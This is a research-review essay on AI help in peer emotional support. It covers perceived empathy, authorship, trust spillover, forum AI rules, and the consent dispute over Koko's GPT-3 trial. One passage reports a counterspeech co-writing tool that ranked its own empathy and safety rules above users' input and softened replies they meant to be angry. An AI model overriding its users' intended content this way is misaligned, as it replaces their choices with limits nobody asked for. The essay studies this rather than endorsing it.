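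People's attitudes to AI affect their ratings. Festor and colleagues found that people with a more positive view of AI rated the advice higher in general. They also suggest that people may be getting used to AI-written text, which could explain why their label effects were weak. Tagesson and Stenseke describe an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Those who expected a caring AI found it more empathic than the others did, and the effect was stronger for a more sophisticated AI.

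Tracking ratings as people get used to AI help could separate prejudice against machines from the loss of a signal of care. If people merely dislike machines, ratings of messages labelled as AI-assisted should gradually rise to the level of unlabelled ones. If AI help weakens evidence of care, the gap might instead close because ratings of unlabelled messages fall, as Perry expects. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a release about the research by Rubin and colleagues, quotes Perry's warning that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". A study that measured only the gap could mistake this fall for acceptance.

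### Must comfort cost something?

Some researchers doubt that comfort must take effort to give. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, is the best-known case for this view. They set aside whether an AI can feel anything and focus on whether the recipient feels understood and cared for. People cry over television characters they know are fictional, so they may also draw real comfort from concern they know is simulated. AI also lacks some human failings. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire, avoid strangers, favour its own group or treat others unfairly to help the person it was comforting. But they tested only one chatbot, and its good behaviour in those tests does not show that it would give good support over months.

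Inzlicht and colleagues set the condition that users must know where the empathy comes from, calling it "unethical for technologies to rely on human naivete for their efficacy". They accept that Perry raises an important point, that recipients may feel most cared for when someone chose to make the effort, but call it an open question. Later findings on perceived effort give that point some support. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that people might leave the work of empathy to AI, and the experiments in *Go Cry to GPT* have since found people doing so. But they also think AI could make people better at expressing empathy if they used it as a tool, which is roughly what HAILEY was for.

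Inzlicht and Perry later reviewed the evidence with Ong and Amit Goldenberg in *AI-Generated Empathy* and agreed on the main findings. They disagree about how much the source ought to matter.

Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, object to the idea that the value of empathy depends on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They also reject the argument that empathy is valuable because it takes effort. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and some were more willing to hug a member of another group. They doubt that the person hugged would find the hug less genuine after learning this. They also think attitudes to AI will change, especially once systems adapt to one person instead of sympathising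 with everyone in the same way.

The hug is a weaker example than it looks, because someone still had to cross a room to give it. Even if people believe empathy is plentiful, each act of it takes effort. The parent example is more useful, but it has consequences for both sides of the argument about peer support. If empathy has value whatever the recipient believes, a caring supporter who borrows a sentence from an AI has given something real, even if the seeker doubts it. An indifferent supporter who sends a moving AI draft has given much less, whether or not the seeker finds out. The supporter's concern would then matter more than the AI label, and ratings of the text can't measure that concern.

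How much AI help matters also depends on what the seeker wants. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses need different parts of empathy. An online service that answers medical questions needs a tone kind enough for patients to listen and ask again. In long-term care, patients also have to feel that someone is truly motivated to help them. Support forums get both kinds of request. A seeker who asks how to word an email to a difficult boss may not mind an AI-assisted answer, but one who can't face another day at work may mind a great deal.

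Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, questions how impressive AI empathy is. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Thornton compares it to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of a cow at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Thornton argues that a model trained on the comforting words of many people similarly averages out individual clumsiness. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science.

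The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't actually average sentences, and developers also train models on what people rate highly. But it explains why an AI's wording can be better than most people's without the AI caring about anyone. It also suggests why a seeker might feel differently about a message on learning that AI helped write it. "It must be a real struggle!" works because so many people have said something like it to others. The supporter's own "I'm there for you" is just as common, but it is an offer from one person to another.

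Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo, which has no active ingredient but can still make patients feel better because they believe in it. A doctor who secretly prescribes sugar pills may relieve a patient's pain and still wrong the patient. Similarly, Thornton argues, even clear benefits may not justify using empathic AI. For AI-assisted support, the comparison fits only the part of comfort that depends on believing a person wrote the words. That part seems fairly small in ratings of single replies, but the ethical question remains because a seeker may object to the deception itself.

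### Does light editing cost less than a full draft?

If seekers value effort, light AI editing should count against a supporter less than sending a full AI draft, because the supporter still did most of the work. The character account leads to a similar answer, since a warm reply remains harder for someone who doesn't care to produce when AI supplies less of it. Perry's account is less definite, as the conference abstract says that both AI-edited and AI-generated replies lose credibility but doesn't rank them. If readers simply dislike machines, there is no clear reason to expect a difference, because any trace of AI might put them off.

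Some evidence suggests that a message counts for less the more AI seems to have helped write it. Nakano and colleagues found that ratings fell as AI's stated share of the text grew, and Rubin and colleagues found that they fell as suspicion of AI help grew, though neither result is firm.

Other evidence suggests that any AI involvement makes a message count for less. Medical answers that a doctor had revised lost as much value as answers credited to AI alone. Khadpe's label referred only to "parts" of the message, yet it removed all of the apology's value as evidence. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an early version of the paper by Rubin and colleagues, included replies that participants believed were written by a human and edited by AI, or the reverse. Believing that AI was involved at all lowered participants' ratings of empathy, support and positive emotion.

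These results don't necessarily conflict. Nakano told readers exactly how much AI had contributed, while Khadpe's readers saw only a vague label and may have assumed that AI did most of the writing. So if a platform marks a reply only as AI-assisted, a supporter who accepted one suggestion could lose nearly as much credit as one who had AI write the whole reply.

The evidence of a difference is clearer for writers, though it comes from other kinds of writing. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) studied people writing replies that push back against online posts. AI help made the tone feel less authentically their own, but only those who wrote with the AI without guidance felt that the message reflected their real thoughts less. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, people who used more of the AI's suggestions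 felt less in control of what they wrote. Kim and colleagues found that writers' sense of ownership depended less on the amount of AI text than on who began and directed the reply. A supporter who types "Don't worry! I'm there for you" and then accepts an AI edit may feel more like the author than someone who starts from an AI draft.

Coaching should reduce a message's value the least, since the supporter still writes every word. Landes and Everett argue for this general kind of use in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, and both the effort and character accounts support it. A coached reply still takes time, and practice doesn't give an indifferent person a quick way to seem concerned.

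A better test of light editing would give seekers labels that describe the supporter's part as well as the AI's. Khadpe and colleagues propose designs that show how long someone spent on a message or that they struggled to find the words. One group of seekers could see "written with the help of AI" and another "I wrote this myself, and AI suggested the first line". The second label should restore much of the lost credit if seekers care about effort, but make little difference if they simply dislike machines.

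## What does AI help do to authorship and trust in a support community?

Supporters who write with AI can still feel that a reply is their own as long as they decided what it should say, though their sense that it is in their own voice suffers more. Once members of a community know that AI may have written any reply, they may also start to doubt the ones that people wrote alone, a loss of trust that no single supporter would notice. Most of the evidence about supporters comes from 15 interviews, and most of the evidence about trust comes from settings where people weren't seeking emotional support.

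### Fifteen people try PeerPen

Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, gave PeerPen a *Generate* button for drafting replies and an *Improve* button for revising them. *Improve* suggests separate edits, showing the old wording struck through in red and the new wording in green, and the supporter accepts or ignores each one. Both buttons use versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model with openly available weights. The researchers had adapted it in earlier work, using exchanges from r/SuicideWatch and the community's votes to indicate which replies members preferred.

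Fifteen adults in the United States, 12 of them aged 19 to 24, each spent about an hour on a video call. They replied to four or five real posts from mental health communities while thinking aloud, then discussed the experience. They had to try both buttons in the first few tasks, and could then use either as they liked. Eight described themselves as observers, who read support forums but rarely reply.

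Participants rated their final replies highly on a five-point scale, at about 4.6 for empathy and 4.8 for readability, with almost no difference between drafted and revised replies. Revised replies scored higher on practical guidance, at 4.24 against 3.82. Because participants were rating their own comments, 17 drafted and 54 revised, the scores are weak evidence of how someone seeking support would receive them.

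### Writing first or editing a draft

Participants' comments show that it mattered to them who started the reply. One called the work "about a 50-50 effort" and was most comfortable writing a reply and then asking for improvements. Two others felt they were cleaning up after the system. One of them complained of "editing a lot of the work done by the AI" and wanted PeerPen to tidy up their own writing instead.

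The job-stress exchange shows why it might matter whether the supporter or the software writes first. A supporter who has typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you" has already decided to reassure the seeker and offer company. When the software then suggests "It must be a real struggle!", the supporter can compare it with what they meant to say. One participant described asking themselves "what would I rather say" as they looked at the two versions. A supporter who starts from a finished draft has nothing of their own to compare it with. They can only judge whether the draft is acceptable, and they could approve one that contains none of the thoughts they would have had.

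Revision did not preserve everyone's voice. Participants rated revised replies 4.22 on average for keeping their style, but the scores varied more than on any other question. One participant said, "It doesn't match my voice," and found that the tool saved no effort because its output was not what they wanted to say. Two participants said they would normally mention an experience of their own, which PeerPen could not do for them.

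The interviews can't show how much it matters whether people write first or start from a draft. Nobody assigned participants to one order or the other, and they could press *Improve* on text that *Generate* had written, so the 54 revised replies probably include some that began as the participant's own writing and some that began as a generated draft. Experiments on other kinds of messages test the effect of order better.

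### What experiments on other messages show

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* comes closest to testing whether the timing of AI help matters. In its trial, 550 people wrote replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, to get AI help while writing, or to finish a draft before AI help became available. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how well their message conveyed their authentic tone and their authentic thoughts.

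| How people wrote | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Own draft first, AI rewriting afterwards | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| AI help while writing, through preset buttons | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| AI help while writing, through open chat | 5.83 | 5.91 |

Writing first did not protect people's tone, which fell by about half a point in all three AI groups. Their thoughts were better preserved, but about as well with the preset buttons as after writing first. So people can apparently keep their meaning while losing some of their tone. PeerPen's small, separate edits may preserve more of a writer's voice than rewriting a whole draft does, though nobody has compared the two. The researchers also left out 31 people who had access to the AI and never used it. Some of them may have cared most about using their own words, so the true loss may be larger.

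Arguing about vaccines is very different from comforting someone, and people may give up their tone more readily when they want to win. The gratitude-writing experiment in *Supporting Without Taking Over* is emotionally closer to comforting someone. In it, 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a private reflection. GPT-4o suggested how to continue the sentence whenever people in one half paused. It only asked the other half questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby.

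People who got questions claimed more of the text as their own on a slider between "me" and "AI", but the difference was small and disappeared on a separate set of questions about ownership. People who got suggested wording accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections, but those who accepted more tended to feel less like the owner (a correlation of −0.43). That link could run either way, since someone who cares less about a text may accept more suggestions. Nobody in the experiment wrote without AI, so it can't show how much AI help reduces authenticity overall. About 8% of those who left comments raised the matter themselves, including one who found the suggestions "more fake and inauthentic".

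The conflict was sharper in replies to hate speech. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, had ten people test a tool that required them to enter their own ideas before it offered three editable replies. Participants mostly agreed that they felt responsible for the result, and one said the statement "was based on my idea" even though they had not written every sentence. They were least positive about how natural the replies felt. One said "No, I don't understand" in objection to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from."

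The tool's instructions ranked empathy and safety above the user's own input, so it softened replies that people had meant to be angry. Peer supporters want to be kind, so they would have this problem less often, but it might still come up when they try to be blunt. The study had ten participants, who all wrote unaided first and with the tool second, so it can suggest a problem but not measure it.

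*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. A supporter who feels like the proofreader of an AI-generated reply may therefore post it under their own name without hesitation.

### More willing to reply, but not to every post

The main benefit PeerPen's users reported was the courage to reply. Several of the observers said they had kept quiet because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies, and that the tool would make them more willing to answer. One said, "I had more energy to respond to different things." Many posts on support forums go unanswered, so a tool that got even a few silent readers to reply could matter more than one that polished the replies of regulars.

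Experiments that measured willingness to post are less encouraging. In the vaccine trial, people with AI help considered their replies more effective than people without it considered theirs, but they were no more willing to post them. In Schmidt and Koch's study, willingness rose for four people, fell for two and stayed the same for four. Neither study looked separately at people who had stayed silent for fear of wording a reply badly, so PeerPen's observers may gain something that the averages don't show. Finding out whether they actually reply would require a test on a live forum.

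Five participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer people who were suicidal or in deep distress, and several said they would refuse however good the text was. One said that generating such a reply "feels... fake". The only moderator in the group liked the idea of building PeerPen into Reddit, but warned that a suicidal person who found out about the AI might think, "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write". Another participant disagreed, saying AI help is most useful in dangerous situations because people panic and don't know what to say.

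Supporters who use AI help and those who refuse it both have a point, because the posts that most frighten supporters into silence are also the ones where a reply written with AI seems most offensive. Some evidence from people seeking support favours those who refuse. *Young people find comfort in AI-generated responses* (2024) reports a university study in which young people accepted AI replies about relationships and physical health but preferred human ones about suicidal thoughts. The study compared AI replies with human replies, so it doesn't show how they would feel about a reply from a person who had some help from AI.

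### Saved effort may be saved attention

The participant who reported having more energy was also the most worried about where it came from. They said that generating a reply "almost detaches someone" from the person on the other side, because the supporter no longer has to ask how they would want to be treated in that person's place. Finding words for someone in distress usually means imagining how that person will read them, and neither side may notice when a supporter skips that step. Another participant gave the extreme example of a supporter who tells someone in despair "I'm really glad to hear that" because they posted a draft without reading it.

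AI help does not always save effort, though. Nine of Schmidt and Koch's ten participants took longer with the tool, and the average time per reply rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. The tool had them supply an idea and choose among three replies, which seems to account for the extra time. But they may have spent that time comparing suggestions rather than thinking about the other person. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking supporters, after they reply with or without AI, what the seeker had written.

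Kim and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of what supporters may worry about and why. They also revealed a distinction between deciding what to say and supplying the words, which a questionnaire written in advance might have missed. They can't show how common any view is, so five uneasy participants out of 15 does not mean that a third of supporters would be uneasy. Participants who described how a seeker would feel were imagining it. The sample also leans towards people open to AI help, because several communities refused to let the researchers recruit there and some people who heard about the study objected to it. Opposition on real forums is probably stronger than these interviews suggest.

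### Doubt about replies that people wrote alone

Kim and colleagues describe authorship spillover, in which doubt about AI use spreads to replies written without AI. One participant expected that if people knew such a tool existed, they would doubt whether any comment was genuine. Another imagined a seeker wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Better AI replies would not solve this, because the doubt comes from knowing that AI could have been involved. But the participants were predicting the effects of a tool that no forum had adopted.

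A 2019 experiment offers a partial test. Maurice Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and led them to believe that either the host or an AI had written each one, though people had written them all. Readers who thought AI had written every profile trusted the hosts about as much as readers who thought people had. Readers who thought they were seeing a mixture trusted hosts less if the profile was labeled as AI-written or seemed to be. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

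This supports part of the worry about spillover. Hosts who had written their own profiles lost trust because readers suspected AI, and a peer supporter could too. But in the mixed set, readers distrusted the profiles they suspected, and the results do not show that this distrust spread to all the others. A forum could therefore have many wrongly suspected supporters without a general collapse of trust.

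The experiment also suggests that trust suffers most while only some people use AI. Trust in the Airbnb hosts recovered once everybody used it, but trust in a support forum probably would not. Airbnb guests use a profile as a clue to whether the host is reliable and the room is clean, whereas people come to a support forum for the replies themselves.

Later work has mostly found the same penalty in other settings. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists studies that found it in chats, online dating and email. The exception is *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), which found no such penalty but cautions that people may judge AI differently on a business platform like Airbnb than among friends.

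A 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues, as described in slides from MIT, compared how much people liked chat partners who actually used "smart replies", the ready-made answers that some messaging apps suggest, with how much they liked partners they believed were using them. Actual use made the conversation warmer and the partner better liked, while suspected use made the partner less liked. As with the suspicious readers in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the suspicion may not have caused all of the dislike, because people may also suspect a partner they already find cold.

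If this carries over to peer support, a supporter who uses AI discreetly may benefit while someone who merely sounds like AI is penalized, because readers are bad at telling the two apart. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites six experiments in which more than 4,600 people could not reliably distinguish AI-written descriptions of a person from human ones.

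When readers can't tell which replies were written with AI, most of their suspicion can fall on honest people who wrote every word themselves. Suppose that a forum gets 100 replies, that supporters wrote 20 of them with AI, and that readers suspect 30. On average, those readers will suspect 6 of the 20 AI-assisted replies and 24 of the 80 human ones.

Similar suspicion already appears in book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who accused books of being AI-generated although the books could not contain text from a language model. The researchers call these isolated accusations "ambient suspicion" and think that "AI-generated" is becoming shorthand for formulaic writing. They separate these from cases in which several reviewers independently accused the same book. Some of those cases had supporting evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist. Several readers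 rarely check a support reply in this way, because only a few people may ever read it closely.

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), which examines how people identify AI writing in everyday life, argues that calling a text AI is partly a way to police the writer, and that people respond by avoiding words that might get them accused. This could be a particular problem for peer supporters, because AI replies now follow a template that includes phrases such as "that sounds really hard", which people used out of ordinary kindness long before language models did. A supporter who is afraid of sounding like a machine might leave out something the seeker needed to hear.

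### How communities set rules

PeerPen's users also expected sameness to be a problem, and one predicted "very monotonous responses" if everyone on Reddit had the tool. None of the studies of real communities described here measured whether replies on a support forum have become more alike as AI use has spread. Evidence from other platforms is mixed. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) suggests that readers are not avoiding such posts. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that after a petition site introduced AI, what people wrote changed but what their petitions achieved did not. Engagement is also a poor measure of whether someone in distress felt that anybody cared.

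The most relevant study of support forums, *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, examines whether AI replies follow community norms. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) listed the written and unwritten norms of five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use, had GPT-4 answer support-seeking posts from 2018 to 2021, and used another model to judge the answers. About 85% of the answers avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% did not match what the seeker had asked for.

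Those figures describe an older model working alone, and a supporter who edited the drafts might have caught many of the failures. The researchers also found that some norms, such as sharing lived experience, depend on the writer being human. An AI can follow them only by making something up, and better models would not remove this problem.

Platforms leave most decisions about AI to the communities. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that social media companies generally extend their existing rules to AI content instead of writing new ones. On Reddit, volunteer moderators fill the gap in different ways:

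- r/AskReddit bans machine-generated content in the same rule as spam, as *MoMoE* (2025) records.
- r/Suboxone, one of the recovery communities that Mittal and colleagues studied, encourages members to disclose AI use.
- Some creative communities ban AI work, others ration it, for example to one post a week, and many do not mention it, according to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026).
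- r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with AI companions, requires posts to be at least 95% human-written outside certain threads, as *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports.

The last rule is striking because the members like AI and still want to hear from one another. Applied to a support forum, it would exclude HAILEY's version of the job-stress reply and allow any reply written after coaching. But a percentage doesn't measure what mattered most to PeerPen's users, because a supporter could rewrite an AI draft in their own words and comply even though the AI had decided what to say.

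Moderators would also struggle to enforce a ban. Readers can't reliably spot AI text, and detection software makes mistakes. The detector in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues flagged some conversations by people who were supposed to be writing unaided. A moderator who deleted flagged replies would probably remove some that people had struggled to write themselves. Mittal and colleagues consider blanket bans and compulsory disclosure impractical. A narrower option is to ban accusations of AI use, as r/aiArt does by forbidding members to question whether an image came from AI. On a support forum, such a rule would at least spare people seeking support from reading arguments about whether AI wrote the replies to them.

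Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms record whether each reply was generated, revised or lightly assisted by AI, and let each community decide what to allow and what to display. A community could then switch off drafting but keep revision, for example. If members trusted the labels, they might also stop doubting unlabelled replies, since *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites research suggesting that readers take unlabelled text to be human-written. But a platform can record only the help that it provides. If a supporter pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT, the reply would carry no label, and would look more human than a labelled reply whose writer had accepted a single suggestion.

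## What did Koko's live trial show, and did its users consent?

Koko, a peer support service, tested replies drafted with AI on people who came to it for help, and they reportedly rated these above replies that volunteers wrote alone. The trial is better known for the claim that the replies stopped working once people learned about the AI. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, later gave a different account of what that claim meant, and Koko does not appear to have published data for either account. By Morris's account, recipients could see that a bot had helped with a reply. But Koko never separately asked them to join a study, and neither Morris nor Koko has described asking them to share their words with an AI company.

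### How Koko worked

Koko is a nonprofit that grew out of Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab, according to Closegap, a partner organisation. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* describes an earlier version of the service, in which someone posted about a stressful situation and another user sent back a short reply. The two couldn't continue the conversation. A chatbot called KokoBot carried the messages between them and taught users to reply with acceptance and a more hopeful view of the problem. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko said that more than 2 million people, most of them adolescents, had used its services.

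The introduction to Koko's server on the chat platform Discord promised "real people who truly get you", according to Edwards's Ars Technica article *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. Reporters for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) tried the service and had to help someone else while they waited for their own reply. The bot offered them openings such as "I've been there" and "Sorry to hear this :(" and asked them to add a few sentences. So even a reply written without AI could start with a ready-made phrase, including a claim of shared experience.

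### What Morris reported

In October 2022, Koko let helpers use GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to draft their replies. They could send a draft unchanged, edit it or reject it. Koko ended the test after a few days, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

Morris announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. About 4,000 people had received support written with GPT-3, and the test had covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated messages "composed by AI (and supervised by humans)" significantly higher than messages by humans alone (p < .001). Response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

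These results are hard to interpret because Morris didn't report the size of the difference in ratings, the rating scale or how many people gave ratings. A p-value below .001 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but in a large sample even a tiny difference can give a p-value that low. With 15,000 independent ratings in each group, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be enough, which is a sixth of the modest gain in the HAILEY trial.

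The number of AI-assisted replies is uncertain. Gizmodo reports that helpers sent 30,000 of them. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, a newsletter article, reports that Koko offered the option on 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted it about half the time. Depending on which report is right, the average recipient got roughly four to eight AI-assisted replies.

Helpers also chose when to use GPT-3, and neither Morris nor Koko has described any random assignment. The ratings would overstate the AI's benefit if helpers used it mostly for posts that were easy to answer, and understate it if they used it when they were stuck. The claim that replies were faster is easier to believe, since approving a draft takes less time than writing one. But a helper who replies in well under a minute has little time to read the post, think about the person and check the draft.

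### Who knew about the AI?

In the same thread, Morris explained why Koko had withdrawn the feature: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." He added that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress, and that the benefit disappeared once Koko told them.

Morris began to correct that impression the next day. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) quotes his tweets from that Saturday, saying that the feature was "opt-in" and that "everyone knew about the feature" while it was live. He then told Vice that every AI-assisted message had carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that Koko had told users about the idea when they joined. Morris's post on Koko's site, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being*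 (2023), repeated that recipients always saw when the bot had helped. Finally, he told Gizmodo that the "people" in his original tweet were himself and his team.

New Scientist updated its article after Morris's clarification, but Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* still reports that users did not appear to have received any warning up front. No outside party seems to have checked what recipients saw during the trial, so the evidence that they saw the note comes only from Koko, though its post did refer readers to an example.

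"Opt-in" probably describes the helpers, who could choose whether to use GPT-3. The person who received a reply could only read the note or not, as Morris put it. KokoBot already carried every message on the service, so a recipient could easily have read "in collaboration with kokobot" as a delivery notice. The note did not say that a language model might have written every sentence, and it appeared on a service that had promised real people. Recipients may not have understood the note, and nobody asked them what they thought it meant.

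The dispute affects what the trial shows as well as whether it was ethical. If recipients saw and understood the note, their high ratings were for openly AI-assisted replies, and the trial suggests that people seeking support can prefer such replies to unaided ones. If they missed or misread it, the ratings show only how people respond when they don't know about the AI. In either case, the trial provides no comparison of ratings before and after people learned about the AI, though the original tweet seemed to describe one. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that ratings fell once users knew, but it gives no figures, and Morris's later account contradicts it.

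Morris told Gizmodo that the replies were well written but "sort of formulaic", and told Vice that over time he could tell which ones helpers had hardly edited. That fits the later finding that AI comfort follows a template. But Morris ran the service and had many replies to compare, while the average recipient saw a handful. It is a reasonable hypothesis that regular users would form the same impression, but testing it would require asking them.

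### What Koko has published since

In its January 2023 post, Koko said that its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including ethical review, but gave no data from the trial. It doesn't appear to have published any trial data since, although it takes part in other research. Closegap credits its platform with more than nine peer-reviewed publications, including three randomised trials.

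By October 2025, Koko was offering short self-guided programmes, Morris told Kantor (2025) in *We have to reach young people where they are*. He described a trial in which Koko's programme beat its rivals on 10 of 12 measures. The trial appears to be *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression*, which randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with depressive symptoms to one of 12 programmes or a control group. When Kantor asked what Koko had tried that didn't work, Morris mentioned relying too heavily on particular social media platforms and weaker results in India, but not GPT-3.

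The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished. Koko's failure to publish its data is a particular loss because so little of the evidence on AI-assisted replies comes from people actually seeking support. Even a table of ratings by type of reply, with the number of raters, would have been useful.

### Was the trial exempt from informed consent?

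Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study after learning that it is research, what it involves, how it might harm or help them, and that they can refuse or leave. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants, usually reviews the plan first. It can waive consent in some cases or find a low-risk study exempt from full review.

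Koko's trial had no such review. Morris argued that it "would be exempt" and gave several reasons:

- Everyone had to give consent to use the service.
- The test was a product feature, not a university study, and Koko had no plan to publish it.
- It added no risk and involved no deception.
- Koko collected no email addresses, phone numbers, usernames or other identifying details.
- Similar but more complex research by Koko had been exempt.

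Morris may well have been right that the law did not require Koko to get approval. Edwards first reported that research without consent was generally illegal, then corrected the article because the federal rules cover only federal research projects. Those rules also define research as work designed to produce general knowledge, which is why a plan not to publish might matter. But Morris publicly announced the results, with a p-value, as a lesson about AI and empathy. A bad reply also posed the same risk to recipients whether or not Koko meant to publish.

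The other arguments have similar gaps. Removing names protects privacy, but it doesn't make a reply safe, and it makes anyone the reply hurt harder to find. Nobody had established how GPT-3's drafts affected people in distress, so the claim of no added risk assumed an answer to a question the test could have investigated. Helpers did review the drafts, but they were ordinary Koko users, and many were probably struggling themselves.

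Who decides on an exemption also matters. The HAILEY study was exempt too, but under a University of Washington IRB reference number. Researchers can still inform people when a study is exempt from full review. In a notice, Sharma and colleagues told the people who rated replies that they were in a study, who was running it, and that they could quit at any time without penalty. This was easier than informing someone who had come to Koko for help, because the raters had come to take part in research.

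Ethicists and researchers objected mainly to concealment and the lack of independent review. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called using AI without informing users "grossly unethical", and Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario told Vice that deceiving participants needs a good reason. The concealment objection is much weaker if every recipient saw a clear note, which is disputed. The objection about review applies either way, and Caplan wanted a committee to examine any such experiment before, during and after it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether Koko was leaving its helpers accountable for whatever the AI suggested.

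Having a machine write to suicidal teenagers carries different risks from changing a button's colour. Koko's supporters could still argue that services change their features all the time without a committee, and that requiring review of each change would slow improvements that help people. Torous's standard was that a service that goes beyond normal care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose" what it is doing.

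### Are terms of service enough?

Morris relied partly on the consent users must give to use Koko. People in distress are in a poor position to read terms of service, and they can't easily go elsewhere if refusing means losing access to help. Advertising Law Updates' *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, a law firm's note, suggests that companies consider what a reasonable consumer would expect even where the law doesn't require consent. Someone who joined a service promising "just people like you" would reasonably expect people to write the replies, even if the terms allowed otherwise.

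An onboarding notice is better because it comes before the first post and can be short. But someone who joins in March may have forgotten it by the time they post during a crisis in October. A note on each reply doesn't rely on the seeker's memory, but it arrives too late to give them a choice. Koko could have avoided both problems by asking people, as they posted, whether they were happy for a helper to use AI.

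That question would deal only with the replies. Koko's trial involved three separate permissions, and a person might reasonably give one and refuse another.

| Consent to | What the seeker would be agreeing to | What Koko offered, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted replies | A helper may send words that an AI wrote | An introduction at sign-up and a note on each such reply |
| Being studied | Koko may compare people's ratings and announce the results | General consent to use the service |
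| Sharing one's words | An AI company may receive and process the post | No specific request that Morris or Koko has described |

A single box marked "I agree" can't show which parts of the trial a user accepts. The person with the stressful job might welcome a better-worded reply and not mind Koko counting ratings, but object to a technology company receiving what they wrote about their boss. Someone else might not care where the text goes but want every word of the answer to come from a person.

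Kim and colleagues add that individual consent may not be enough on a forum, a problem they call collective consent. One member's decision to use AI changes the environment for everyone else, who may have joined expecting human support. Letting members help set the rules, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would give a community some control. But a person in distress who joins after a vote would have had no say in it, so they would still need to be told about the AI.

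### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In the public argument about Koko, people said little about where users' words went. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only as an online service, so Koko had to send the seeker's post to an outside computer to get a draft. Koko may have stored no names, but people often include identifying details in their posts. An earlier dispute over Crisis Text Line, the volunteer text service, shows how much people care about where their messages go.

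From 2016, Crisis Text Line removed identifying details from transcripts and shared them with approved academic researchers. On its website, it promised never to share them for commercial use ("Never ever ever"). According to Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, the promise was gone from the website by late July 2017. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was created that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the transcripts to develop customer service software. The same person was chief executive of both organisations.

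Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing within days. Its statement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, accepted that its community didn't want this, "even though the data is handled securely, anonymized and scrubbed" of identifying information. Many critics thought scrubbing the data didn't address the problem. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported sharing such data for academic research, but argued that commercial use of crisis messages crossed an ethical line however carefully they were processed. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting if the crisis line replied that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool.

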